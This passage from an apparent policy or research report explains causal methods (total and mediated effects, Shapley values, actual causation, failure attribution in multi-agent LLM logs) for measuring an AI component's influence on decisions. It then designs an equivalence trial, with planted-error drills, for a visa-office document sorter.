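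The court has not decided how much Workday's software influenced employers. On 9 March 2027, Lin will hear Workday's motion to break up the collective and the plaintiffs' request for class actions.

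## Causal methods for attributing an outcome to one component

The bail and child protection trials each switched one tool on and off. Many pipelines contain several components whose effects depend on one another, so there is more than one correct answer to how much one of them contributed. Researchers have developed several methods that answer different versions of this question.

For example, a visa office might use two programs, a sorter and a scorer, on 1,000 applications. The sorter files each document in a folder, but it mistakenly puts 100 applicants' employer letters under "translations". The scorer reads only the "supporting evidence" folder, so it finds no proof of a job for those 100 applicants and rates them high-risk. Officers refuse all 100, although they all qualify for a visa. If the sorter is off, the scorer reads the whole file and finds the letters, and if the scorer is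 off, officers read every folder and find them. The 100 wrongful refusals therefore happen only when both programs are on.

### The total effect of an intervention

The total effect is the change in an outcome when someone changes one component and leaves the rest of the pipeline alone:

total effect = outcome with the component on − outcome with it off

The sorter's total effect is 100 wrongful refusals if the scorer is on and zero if it is off. The scorer's effect depends on the sorter in the same way. A component's total effect therefore means little without a description of the pipeline in which it was measured.

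The analyst also has to decide what "off" means. In the example, switching off the sorter leaves the documents in one pile. If the office would otherwise employ a clerk who misfiles 30 letters, using the sorter instead adds only 70 wrongful refusals. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, call the substitute a "null policy" and treat it as part of the claim. *Agents that Matter* (2026) found that the choice affected results in some teams of language-model agents. Removing agents made a few of them look important, whereas replacing their models or improving their prompts spread the importance more evenly.

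Random assignment can measure a total effect, as in the bail trials, as long as the treatment of one file doesn't affect another. If the office can grant only 800 visas, a wrongful refusal in one group may free a place for someone in the other.

### Direct and indirect effects through an officer

A high score could lead to a refusal by two routes. The officer sees it and becomes suspicious. The office's case-management software also reads it, and gives high-risk applicants 7 days to answer the officer's questions instead of 30. To separate the routes, an analyst could show the officer one score and give the software another. The numbers of wrongful refusals among the 100 applicants might be:

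| | Software reads a low score | Software reads a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Officer sees a low score | 0 | 10 |
| Officer sees a high score | 60 | 100 |

The officer's reaction is a mediator, a step between the cause and the outcome. The natural direct effect is the effect of a high score when the officer reacts as if it were low, and the natural indirect effect is the effect of the officer's reaction alone:

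direct effect = 10 − 0 = 10

indirect effect = 60 − 0 = 60

total effect = 100 − 0 = 100

The direct and indirect effects add up to only 70. The other 30 refusals happen when a suspicious officer's question coincides with a short deadline. The officer's route therefore accounts for 60 refusals if the analyst adds it to an office with low scores, but 90 if the analyst removes it from the office as it is. Both figures are accurate, so a software company could cite the 90 while the officers' union cites the 60.

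An ordinary trial, in which the officer and the software always get the same score, reveals only the 0 and the 100. To work out the other two cells, the analyst has to assume that nothing unmeasured affects both the officer's suspicion and the outcome. That assumption could fail if, for example, an untidy file makes the officer suspicious and comes from someone who tends to miss deadlines. Randomising the score doesn't solve this, because it doesn't randomise the officer's suspicion. *On Partial Identification of the Pure Direct Effect* (2015) notes that such assumptions are controversial and may be too restrictive for many health studies.

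A better design assigns the officer's score and the software's score separately, which fills in all four cells. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) argues for defining these effects through interventions, so that evidence can disprove claims about them. Showing officers false scores about real applicants would be hard to justify, but the office could run the test on closed cases.

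The same reasoning extends to longer chains. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) defines the effect along a chosen set of paths without holding the other steps fixed. For example, the sorter can affect a refusal through the scorer or through the folders on the officer's screen. To isolate the path through the scorer, the office could give the scorer the sorted folders and the officer the original pile. If officers still refused 80 of the 100 applicants, that path alone would be enough to cause 80 wrongful refusals.

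### Shapley values

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, divides a joint result among the components that produced it. The analyst imagines installing the components in every possible order, notes how much each one adds when it arrives, and takes the average. For a component i among n components:

share of i = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here S is any set of the other components, |S| is its size, and v(S) is the outcome when only the components in S are on. The sum covers every such set. The visa office's two components can be added in only two orders. The sorter adds nothing if it comes first and 100 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 50. The scorer's share is also 50.

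These shares add up to the 100 refusals that happened, whereas the two removal effects add up to 200 and the effects of adding each program alone add up to zero. Shapley values are therefore convenient for dividing a bill. But the formula gives equal shares to any two components that are interchangeable in it, so the 50–50 split isn't evidence that the two companies were equally careless.

The shares also depend on how the analyst counts components. Suppose the sorter's provider splits it into a scanning module and a filing module, and each refusal requires both modules and the scorer. Each of the three components then gets 33. The scorer's share falls from 50 to 33 and the sorter company's total rises to 67, although every applicant gets the same decision. A regulator that allowed each component 40 refusals would have failed both original programs but would pass all three components after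 the split.

Chaughule and colleagues calculated Shapley values for a pipeline that looks for money laundering in Bitcoin transactions. A language model acts as a judge and writes a verdict that cites regulations. A second check, the gate, cancels the judge's flag if the cited clauses don't support it. Separately, a fixed rule flags any transaction linked to a wallet with a risk score of at least 0.90. Across 120 test cases the pipeline flagged 58.7% on average:

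| Component | Contribution to the flag rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule | +55.4 points |
| Language-model judge | +11.9 points |
| Gate | −8.7 points |

The rule has a very narrow function, since it only compares a number with a threshold, yet it accounted for about 94% of the total. The judge had a much broader function and wrote the explanation, but it contributed little, and all its net contribution came from false alarms. The 120 cases were not a random sample of transactions, so the 94% may not apply to ordinary ones. The rule's share also includes the contribution of the model that scored the wallets, because Chaughule and colleagues did not count that model as a separate component.

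### Actual causes of a single decision

An applicant who was refused a visa may care more about her own case than about averages. The simplest test is whether she would have got the visa without the component. All 100 applicants would have got visas without the sorter, and all would have got them without the scorer, so by this test both components caused every refusal.

The but-for test fails when either of two components would have been enough to produce the outcome, as when a refused file has both a "complex case" label and a fraud flag. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, deal with such cases by letting the analyst change something else first, here by removing the flag. The refusal then depends on the label, so the label counts as a cause. Roughly, the definition allows a change only if the refusal would still happen with the label in place.

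A related measure, the degree of responsibility, depends on how many other components the analyst has to change:

degree of responsibility = 1 ÷ (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of changes that makes the outcome depend on the component. The sorter and the scorer each have a degree of 1, because k is zero. The label and the flag each have a degree of 1/2. In an 11–0 vote, each voter has a degree of 1/6, because five others would have to switch before that voter's own vote could decide the result. The degrees need not add up to 1, because they are not shares.

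Every such claim depends on a model of how the decision happened, and Halpern and Pearl point out that two closely related models can give opposite answers. If the model contains only the label, the flag and the refusal, both the label and the flag are causes. If the model also includes the officer reading the label first and refusing before seeing the flag, only the label is a cause. The definition also has three main versions, but *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) shows that a but-for cause counts as a cause under all of them, so the answer for the sorter and the scorer doesn't depend on which version the analyst picks.

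Shapley values and actual causation can give different results for the same case. In a variant of the Bitcoin pipeline, the fixed rule could also clear a flag if every linked wallet had a low score. In eight tests, the gate had already cancelled all the judge's flags, so the rule had nothing left to clear. The rule's power to clear flags still got a Shapley value of −1/6 because it would have mattered with the gate off. Its actual causation score was zero because it had no effect in those tests. Chaughule and colleagues consider each result correct for the question its method addresses.

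Finding an actual cause requires knowing what would have happened in one particular case. An auditor can rerun a program on the same file, but an officer who has already refused an applicant can't decide the case again uninfluenced by the first decision.

### An information-based measure of human responsibility

Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer's *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses information theory to measure the human's part in a decision. Entropy, written H, measures how uncertain an outcome is. It is zero if officers refuse everyone and highest if they refuse half. The human's responsibility is the share of the uncertainty about decisions that remains once the analyst knows the machine's output:

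human responsibility = H(decision, given the machine's output) ÷ H(decision)

The human's responsibility ranges from 0, when the machine's output predicts every one of the person's decisions, to 1, when the output doesn't help predict them at all. The analyst can calculate it from a log, or from the system's design and assumptions about how well the person and the machine perform. The probabilities must be reasonably stable, and the analyst must include every output the person relied on.

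In the visa office, if officers refuse the 100 high-risk applicants and nobody else, the score predicts every decision and the officers' responsibility is 0. This fits the common-sense view that they followed the score. But the measure would also be 0 if they had ignored the score and refused the same 100 people for good reasons of their own.

The measure also barely distinguishes the two visa tools that officers overrode in 24% of cases. It puts the officers' responsibility at 61% with the tool whose flags they ignored and 60% with the one that caused 60 extra refusals. Like an agreement rate, the measure can't show whether the output changed any decisions.

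### What a provider learns by testing its module alone

The table compares the visa office with the reverse situation, in which either program alone would cause the same 100 wrongful refusals.

| Question | Both programs needed | Either program enough |
|---|---|---|
| How many wrongful refusals stop if the office removes one program? | 100 | 0 |
| How many start if it adds one program to an office with neither? | 0 | 100 |
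| What is each program's Shapley share? | 50 | 50 |
| What is each program's degree of responsibility for one refusal? | 1 | ½ |

An office needs the first row if it has both programs and is deciding whether to switch one off, and the second if it has neither and is deciding whether to buy one. The third could help two companies divide compensation, and the fourth could help explain a refusal to the applicant. Shapley values are 50 in both situations, so the office can't use them to determine whether removing one program would solve the problem.

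Suppose the sorter's provider tests it in an office without a scorer and finds no wrongful refusals. The scorer's provider tests its program on unsorted files and also finds none. Both tests are run properly and reported honestly, but when a second office buys both programs, 100 people are wrongly refused visas. Each test measured the effect of adding one program to an office with neither, but the buyer needed to know the effect of adding it to an office that already had the other.

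A provider can't test its module with every combination of tools a customer might own. Ten other tools that can each be on or off make 1,024 combinations. The provider could instead describe the conditions of its test, for example that officers read every folder and no other program used the folders. A customer with a scorer would then know that the result didn't cover its office.

The customer can run the missing test by randomly assigning files to four groups, with neither program, only the sorter, only the scorer, or both. A panel would have to judge which refusals were wrongful. The results would give the office the first three rows of the table and give a regulator the joint effect of 100, the relevant number under the EU's rule on systems split into several components.

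### An AI and a clinician in a simulated sepsis ward

In the visa example, each officer decides once. An AI and a doctor treating the same patient may respond to each other many times, so the AI's first suggestion can affect the patient through what the doctor does later. In *Agent-Specific Effects*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023) tried to isolate that part of the effect in a simulation of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

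In each round, a simulated AI proposes one of eight treatments, and a simulated clinician accepts it or substitutes another. The aim is to keep the patient alive for 20 rounds or discharge them earlier. The researchers trained the AI with slightly wrong probabilities for how well the drugs work, which gave the clinician a reason to override it. A trust setting determines how often the clinician overrides the AI.

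The researchers generated 100 failed treatments at each level of trust and looked at the alternative actions the AI or the clinician could have taken. They kept the 9,197 alternatives that would have given the patient at least an 80% chance of avoiding the bad outcome. For each alternative action by the AI, they then compared three versions of the case:

1. The AI takes the alternative action, and the researchers record how the clinician responds from then on.
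2. Everything happens as it did.
3. The AI takes its original actions, but the clinician acts as in the first version.

If the patient survives in the third version, the alternative would have helped by changing what the clinician did. The clinician-specific effect is how much the chance of survival increases from the second version to the third.

At a trust level of 0.6, close to 40% of the AI's selected alternatives had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. In many of those cases, the clinician could have achieved most of the alternative's benefit without any change in the AI's actions, but an investigator who looked only at the total effect would conclude that the AI had missed a better treatment. The average clinician-specific effect fell as trust rose, and reached zero when the clinician always followed the AI's advice. An ordinary path-specific effect was sometimes positive even for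 such a clinician, which makes little sense.

The third version never happened, so calculating it requires assumptions about how the same patient would have responded to different treatment. One assumption is that the chance factors behind each event are independent. That assumption could fail if a real doctor notices something that isn't in the record, such as how pale the patient looks, because that fact would affect both the doctor's choice and the patient's recovery.

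Another assumption, noise monotonicity, is that luck works in the same direction under every treatment. If luck helped a patient do unusually well on antibiotics, the same luck would not have produced an unusually bad result on another drug. Records of treatments and outcomes can't test this assumption, because Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that a model satisfying it can reproduce any outcome probabilities the records show.

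The sepsis analysis gave similar patterns when repeated with five other random rankings of the possible events. In a simpler simulation with known answers, however, some wrong rankings caused large errors. The clinician in the sepsis simulation was also equally likely to override the AI whatever the patient's condition, whereas a real doctor would probably override it more often when worried. The sepsis simulation shows how to trace an effect through a person's later actions, but its percentages are weak evidence about real wards.

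*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) extends the method by separating the part of an action's effect that passes through later decisions from the part that passes through changes in the situation. It then uses Shapley values to divide the first part among the decision-makers.

### Which agent caused a failure

Pipelines of language-model agents log every step, and researchers have tested whether a model can read the log of a failed task and find the cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark, which has 184 annotated failures from 127 systems. The goal is to identify the agent and the step responsible for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

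The best of three simple methods named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, and the best at finding the step did so in 14.2%. On the shorter logs, which came from automatically built systems, a random guess would find the right step about 19% of the time. Later methods, which trace how an error spreads from step to step, do much better:

| Method | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
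| Best results of Zhang and colleagues | All | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| EMFA | 58 from a hand-built system | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| EMFA | 126 from automatically built systems | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| DeFA | All | 72.3% | 52.7% |

The EMFA results come from *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), and the DeFA results come from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Newer models also do well with a plain prompt. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* that Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of hand-built logs and GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step in 52.4% of the other logs. These percentages are consistent with samples of about half the benchmark, so they aren't directly comparable with the table.

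Even experts can be unsure which step caused a failure. The experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels and settled them by discussion. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts on a later benchmark disagreed about which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. The paper argues that many failures have several reasonable explanations. For example, one expert may think an agent should have searched the web first, while another accepts its decision to start by writing code.

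Who&When Pro avoids much of this problem by inserting a known error into a recorded run. On 300 of its text logs, Deng and colleagues found the right step 80.3% of the time. But inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, and a high score can also reflect shortcuts. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that on each benchmark it examined, a predictor that never checked one step against another could match or beat GPT-4.1. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends comparing each method with rules that always guess the first, middle or last step.

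Most of these methods estimate from the log what a correction would have done, without making the correction and running the agents again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that researchers can't tell from a finished log whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it. They want researchers to restore the system to the moment before the suspected cause, change only that cause, and let the system continue. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes a similar method, which resamples one step and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts.

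Restoring a pipeline to an exact earlier moment is difficult because the saved copy can leave out something that affects the outcome. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored them and ran a fixed program. With a 5% failure rate, 9 of the 24 restored runs differed from the original, and with a 20% failure rate, 20 of them did. The saved copies didn't include the position of the random number generator. Once they saved and restored that too, all 24 runs matched. Without first checking that restored runs match the original, an auditor who removed a component and saw a different result could mistake chance for the component's effect.

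### Blame for a failure and influence on ordinary decisions

Even a perfect method for finding decisive errors would not measure a component's influence. The method identifies only the earliest error, so it would attribute all 100 wrongful refusals to the sorter and none to the scorer, although removing either program would prevent all of them. It also examines only failures, whereas a law about material influence covers correct decisions too. In the Swedish mammography trial, the AI score changed which women got a diagnosis, apparently for the better, so a list of failures would miss much of its influence.

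A component can also make many mistakes but have little influence on final decisions. The judge in the Bitcoin pipeline wrongly flagged many legitimate transactions, but the gate cancelled most of those flags. To measure such a component's influence, an auditor has to intervene in a sample of all decisions, including those nobody has complained about.

Chaughule and colleagues did this by changing only the risk score that the judge saw. With one of the two language models they tried, the judge flagged no transactions when the score was 0.1 and all of them when it was 0.9. The pipeline's final flag rate moved by only 3.7 points, because the gate rejected nearly all the judge's flags and the fixed rule decided most of the remaining cases. Testing this judge alone would have greatly overstated the score's effect on the final decision, whereas testing the sorter alone would have missed 100 wrongful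 refusals.

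## A worked test of a document sorter

The European Commission gives the example of a visa document sorter that puts each application's documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. It says that a similar tool for organising case files does not "evaluate evidence, set priorities, or influence the assessment". A visa office would have to test whether its sorter influences the assessment, because a specification can't show that it doesn't.

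### The claim

The claim that the sorter has little influence is too vague to test. A testable version is that, at this office, showing officers the sorter's folders and duplicate marks, rather than the same documents in a single pile, changes the refusal rate for visitor visas by less than 2 percentage points. The result would apply only to that office, that kind of visa and the software version tested.

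Evaluators should describe the comparison clearly, according to the UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*. The test is much easier if the sorter would replace a clerk, because officers see the same screen whenever the two agree on how to file the documents. If they disagree in 1% of applications, replacing the clerk can directly change at most 1% of decisions. An office without a clerk can't set a limit this way, because every application looks different to officers without the sorter.

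### A silent run

Hospitals often first test an AI system in a silent trial, also called shadow mode, in which the system processes real cases but staff don't see its output. *The silent trial* describes one for a model that predicts kidney obstruction in infants. The model's AUC, a measure of how well it separates patients with and without the condition, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the trial, no better than chance. The patients' ages and the image format had changed, among other things. After the researchers corrected for these changes, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

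A visa office could likewise run the sorter without acting on its output and check some of its folders by hand. If the staff find no errors in 299 randomly chosen applications, they can be 95% confident that errors affect fewer than 1% of applications. If they found any, they would need a larger sample to support the same claim.

To find out whether the sorter's folders influence officers, the visa office has to let officers see them, which a silent run doesn't allow. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British evaluation that hid an AI system's output from radiologists, partly to eliminate automation bias.

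### The margin

With a 2-point margin, the office would tolerate a change of just under 20 refusals per 1,000 applications. At 100,000 applications a year, that could mean almost 2,000 more people refused.

Medicine has the most developed rules for choosing a margin. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) requires researchers to fix the margin before the trial. To show that two treatments are equivalent, they must justify the margin by what difference would be acceptable for patients. If a trial large enough to rule out an important difference isn't feasible, the agency wants them to say so instead of choosing "an arbitrary achievable margin".

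Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, gives psychologists more freedom. He suggests using the smallest effect their resources let them detect when they have no theoretical or practical reason to choose a particular margin. An office that could spare only 5,000 applications for the test would then choose a margin of about 3.7 points, or 37 refusals per 1,000. Choosing a margin this way may be sensible in basic research, but a visa office knows what a wrongful refusal does to an applicant, so the medical approach suits it better.

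The office should also give the margin to a regulator before the trial starts, so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result. Since 2005, medical journals have required researchers to register trials in advance, partly to limit selective reporting.

### Why "no significant difference" isn't enough

Suppose the office hides the folders on a random 200 of 400 applications. Officers refuse 40 of the 200 without folders (20%) and 48 of the 200 with folders (24%). The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 points fewer refusals to 12 points more. The trial is too small to rule out that the sorter causes 120 extra refusals per 1,000 applications.

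Researchers often make this mistake. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the difference is at least as large as the margin, and checks whether the data rule this out. It consists of two one-sided tests, one for a 2-point increase and one for a 2-point decrease. The sorter passes if the whole 90% confidence interval is between −2 and +2. With 8,700 applications in each group and refusal rates of 20.5% and 20.0%, the interval is about −0.5 to 1.5, so the sorter passes. If the rates are 21.2% and 20.0%, the interval is about 0.2 to 2.2, so it fails.

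A sorter can pass the trial and still do harm. One that causes 15 extra refusals per 1,000 has about a one in five chance of passing a trial of this size. It would almost certainly pass a very large trial, because its effect, 1.5 points, is smaller than the 2-point margin. An office that finds 15 extra refusals per 1,000 unacceptable needs a smaller margin.

### How many applications the trial needs

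The number of applications in each group is:

n = 2p(1 − p)(z for the error rate + z for the power)² ÷ margin²

Here p is the expected refusal rate and the z values come from the normal distribution. The error rate is the chance of passing a sorter whose effect is exactly as large as the margin. At 5%, z is 1.645. The power is the chance that a sorter with no effect on the refusal rate passes. For 90% power, z is also 1.645, because such a sorter can fail by chance in either direction, with a 5% risk each way. With a 20% refusal rate and a 2-point margin:

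n = 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.645 + 1.645)² ÷ 0.02² ≈ 8,700

The European Medicines Agency uses a stricter 95% confidence interval, which lowers the error rate to 2.5% and requires more applications:

| Margin | Applications per group, 5% error | Applications per group, 2.5% error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 8,700 | 10,400 |
| 1 point | 34,600 | 41,600 |
| 0.5 points | 138,500 | 166,300 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of applications the trial needs. An office that would tolerate only five extra refusals per 1,000 needs about 277,000 applications in total, more than many offices receive in a year.

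Published formulas differ slightly. *Some theory on equivalence trials* derives the version above. Penn State's course page *Sample Size and Power* uses a z of 1.282 for 90% power, which gives about 6,900 applications per group. With that many, a sorter with no effect would pass only 80% of the time. Penn State also warns that assuming no true difference is optimistic. If the sorter adds half a point to the refusal rate, the office needs about 12,000 applications per group for a 90% chance of passing at the 2-point margin.

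### Mistakes that help the sorter pass

Careless work usually makes an effect harder to detect, so in an equivalence trial it can make a false claim of equivalence easier to support. For example, if a software fault shows the folders on half the applications that should be without them, a true effect of 3 points will look like 1.5.

The European Medicines Agency calls a trial's ability to detect a real difference "assay sensitivity". It wants researchers to plan how they will assess it, and generally to analyse everyone they randomised. The visa office would therefore need to keep track of applications that officers postpone. If officers postpone difficult applications more often when they have no folders, leaving those out could hide a difference. The office could check whether the sorter would still pass if officers eventually refused all the postponed applications.

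The most direct check in a trial comparing two drugs is a third group that receives a placebo. Similar results for the two drugs mean little if the trial can't distinguish an effective drug from a placebo. A visa office could run a similar check by giving officers test cases with badly wrong folders.

### What equal refusal rates leave open

As in the earlier example of a visa office that hid its fraud flags, a refusal rate of 20% in both groups allows a changed-decision rate anywhere from 0 to 40%. The true rate depends on how many applicants officers would refuse either way:

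changed-decision rate = refusal rate with folders + refusal rate without − 2 × share refused either way

The rate is zero if officers would refuse the same 20% either way, and 40% if they would refuse a completely different 20%. An equivalence test can't narrow this range, however many applications the office includes.

Dividing the applications into groups can lower the maximum share of decisions that the folders could have changed. Suppose officers refuse 2% of 700 straightforward applications and 62% of 300 difficult ones, both with and without the folders. At most 4% of the straightforward decisions can have changed. Among the difficult ones, officers grant 38% either way, so at most 76% can have changed. The maximum for all 1,000 falls from 40% to about 26%. The office must base the groups on information that the sorter can't affect, such as the purpose of the trip.

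### Paired readings

To narrow the range further, the office needs to compare decisions about the same application with and without the folders. It could take 1,000 closed applications and give each to four randomly chosen officers who don't know the original decision. Two would see the folders and two the single pile.

Officers also disagree for reasons unrelated to the sorter. Suppose two officers disagree on 9% of applications when both use the pile or both use the folders, but on 11% when one uses the pile and the other uses the folders. Without the 9% baseline, an auditor might blame the sorter for all 11%.

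If the officers decide independently, the extra 2 points have an exact meaning:

extra disagreement = average of (change in an application's chance of refusal)²

If the sorter moved the chance of refusal from 0% to 100%, or the reverse, in 2% of applications, it would have changed 2% of decisions. If it instead raised or lowered that chance by 50 percentage points in 8% of applications, the extra disagreement would still be 2% (0.08 × 0.5²), but the sorter would have changed about 4% of decisions, counting each 50-point shift as half a decision. For any pattern that produces 2% extra disagreement, the share of decisions changed is between 2% and about 14% (the square root of 0.02).

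This range is much narrower than 0 to 40%, but it is still wide. With 1,000 applications, chance could move the estimate of extra disagreement by a point or two either way, so the office would need several thousand to be confident about an excess this small. Officers may also read closed cases differently because no applicant is waiting for the answer.

### Planting errors

A good sorter makes few mistakes, so an ordinary trial may reveal little about how officers cope with them. The office can plant mistakes deliberately, a technique engineers call fault injection. Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose a similar exercise for AI advice in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*. An organisation discreetly adds mistakes to a system's output and checks whether users notice. They compare this to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own employees.

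To test the sorter, the office could file an employer's letter under "translations", mark a new bank statement as a duplicate of an old one, or leave a document out of the folders. It would record whether the officer found the document and what the officer decided. Hunter and colleagues suggest using mistakes of varying severity when nobody knows in advance how serious a mistake has to be.

The office also needs a comparison group of officers who see the same documents in a single pile, because officers overlook letters there too. Suppose officers miss the letter in 30% of test cases when it is in the wrong folder and 10% when it is in the pile. Misfiling then adds 20 percentage points to the miss rate. If 1% of applications in the silent run had a misfiled key document, and that document decides the outcome in half of those cases, misfiling changes about 1 decision in 1,000 (1% × 20% × 50%).

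No affordable trial could detect an effect that small, so planted errors can support a claim that the refusal rates can't. But the estimate covers only the kinds of error the office thought to plant, and it leaves out any effect of correct folders, such as an officer reading a file less carefully because it looks tidy.

Hiding a real applicant's letter would be indefensible because it could cause a wrongful refusal. But officers who know they are being tested will probably look harder than usual. Hunter and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between realism and risk. A reasonable compromise is to put fictitious applications into the normal queue without telling officers which ones they are.

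The exercise can also change officers' behaviour. Hunter and colleagues warn that it may make employees anxious or too distrustful of the system, and they recommend a debriefing afterwards. The office should therefore plant errors after the main trial, because officers who have just learned to distrust the folders would not show how much the folders normally influence them.

### Effects on particular groups

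An average can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 5% of applicants submit handwritten letters, which the sorter often misfiles, and their refusal rate rises by 20 points. The overall rate rises by only 1 point, so the sorter could pass a test with a 2-point margin.

The UK government advises evaluators to design trials that can detect whether effects differ between subgroups, but this requires a large sample. A trial with 8,700 applications per group would include only about 435 handwritten ones in each, enough to test a margin of about 9 points. To test the 2-point margin for handwritten applications alone, the office would need about 348,000 applications in total. It would be easier to include extra handwritten letters in the silent run and among the planted errors. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* similarly calls for subgroup checks during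 shadow mode, and for stress tests with unusual inputs before a medical system goes live.

### Records and access for auditors

To make the trial checkable, the office should keep a record of each application that includes:

- the group it was in and the version of the sorter
- the folder and any duplicate mark for each document
- which documents the officer opened or moved, and when
- the decision and the reasons for it

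The EU's logging rules for high-risk systems don't cover an exempt sorter, so an office that buys one should require these logs in the contract.

An auditor should be able to recalculate the result from the individual decisions, compare the analysis with the office's registered plan, and run the stored version of the sorter on a sample of the original scans. Without the scans, the auditor could check the arithmetic but not whether the sorter assigns documents to the folders recorded in the log.

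### Updates and changes of use

*Clinical AI Beyond Development* finds little direct evidence of how health organisations monitor, adapt and retire AI models in routine practice, so a visa office has no well-tested procedure to copy. But a sorter is easier to retest than most tools, because the office can run the old and new versions on the same 1,000 archived applications. If their outputs differ on 12, the update can directly change at most about 1.2% of decisions on similar applications.

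That shortcut doesn't work when the office changes how it uses the sorter. Officers may rely on the folders more if managers raise their daily targets, and adding a second program that reads the folders could turn harmless filing errors into refusals. The office would need to run a new trial after either change.

An update can also change the sorter's legal status. The European Commission's draft would exempt a tool that highlights word-for-word differences between an applicant's current and previous statements, but not one that labels those differences as credibility concerns.

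Between trials, the office could keep hiding the folders on a random 2% of applications. With 100,000 applications a year, it could estimate the sorter's effect on refusals each year to within about 1.5 percentage points. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* also recommends clear channels for users to report errors. Those reports help find particular faults but not count them, since officials reported only seven bad asylum summaries in four months.

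### Cost and ethics

The main trial adds less work than its size suggests, because officers would have to decide these applications anyway. If the folders save two minutes per application, withholding them from 8,700 applications adds 290 hours. An office with 100,000 applications a year could finish the trial in about nine weeks with a 2-point margin, or just over eight months with a 1-point margin. Paired readings add more work per application because they don't produce visa decisions. Four readings of 1,000 applications at 10 minutes each would take about 670 hours.

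Preparation has also taken months in hospitals. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* reports that silent evaluations lasted 4.4 months on average, and trials 10.1 months, for tools that predict when patients will deteriorate.

Such studies are rare even in medicine. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization, clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports that researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States. A law that required a full trial of every document sorter would demand more evidence than medical regulators usually get for tools that help diagnose disease.

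One ethical objection is that chance would determine how the office handles a person's application. But if nobody knows whether the folders help or harm applicants, using them for every application is also an experiment, without a comparison group. The UK government encourages evaluators to consult an ethics committee when they design a trial. The office could also protect applicants by having a second officer check every refusal before it goes out, while still using the first officer's decision as the trial's result. First officers shouldn't be told about this check, because knowing about it might make them less careful.

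### Cheaper evidence and weaker claims

An office that can't run a trial can still support more modest claims:

| Evidence | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The sorter is designed only to file documents and mark duplicates | How often it makes mistakes |
| Review of the officers' screen | Officers can reach every document, and nothing on the screen ranks them | Whether officers look |
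| Time logs | Officers opened the documents and had time to read them | Whether the folders affected their decisions |
| Override rate, here the share of documents officers move to another folder | Officers notice some errors | How many errors they miss |

Some of this evidence is better at revealing a problem than at ruling one out. If the logs show that officers made 60% of refusals without opening the "translations" folder, they could easily have missed a letter misfiled there. Even if they opened every folder every time, they may have skimmed the letter because of the folder it was in. An override rate is more informative if the office knows how many errors there were. Officers who move 70 of 100 misfiled letters have noticed at least 70 of them, but a log showing only the 70 moves could come from an office with 70 errors or 700.

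An office that receives 2,000 applications a year would need almost nine years to complete even the smallest trial in the table of sample sizes. It could instead check the sorter's folders by hand and plant errors in test cases. If both checks went well, the office could fairly claim that misfiled documents rarely change its decisions, but not that the sorter as a whole has little influence on those decisions.
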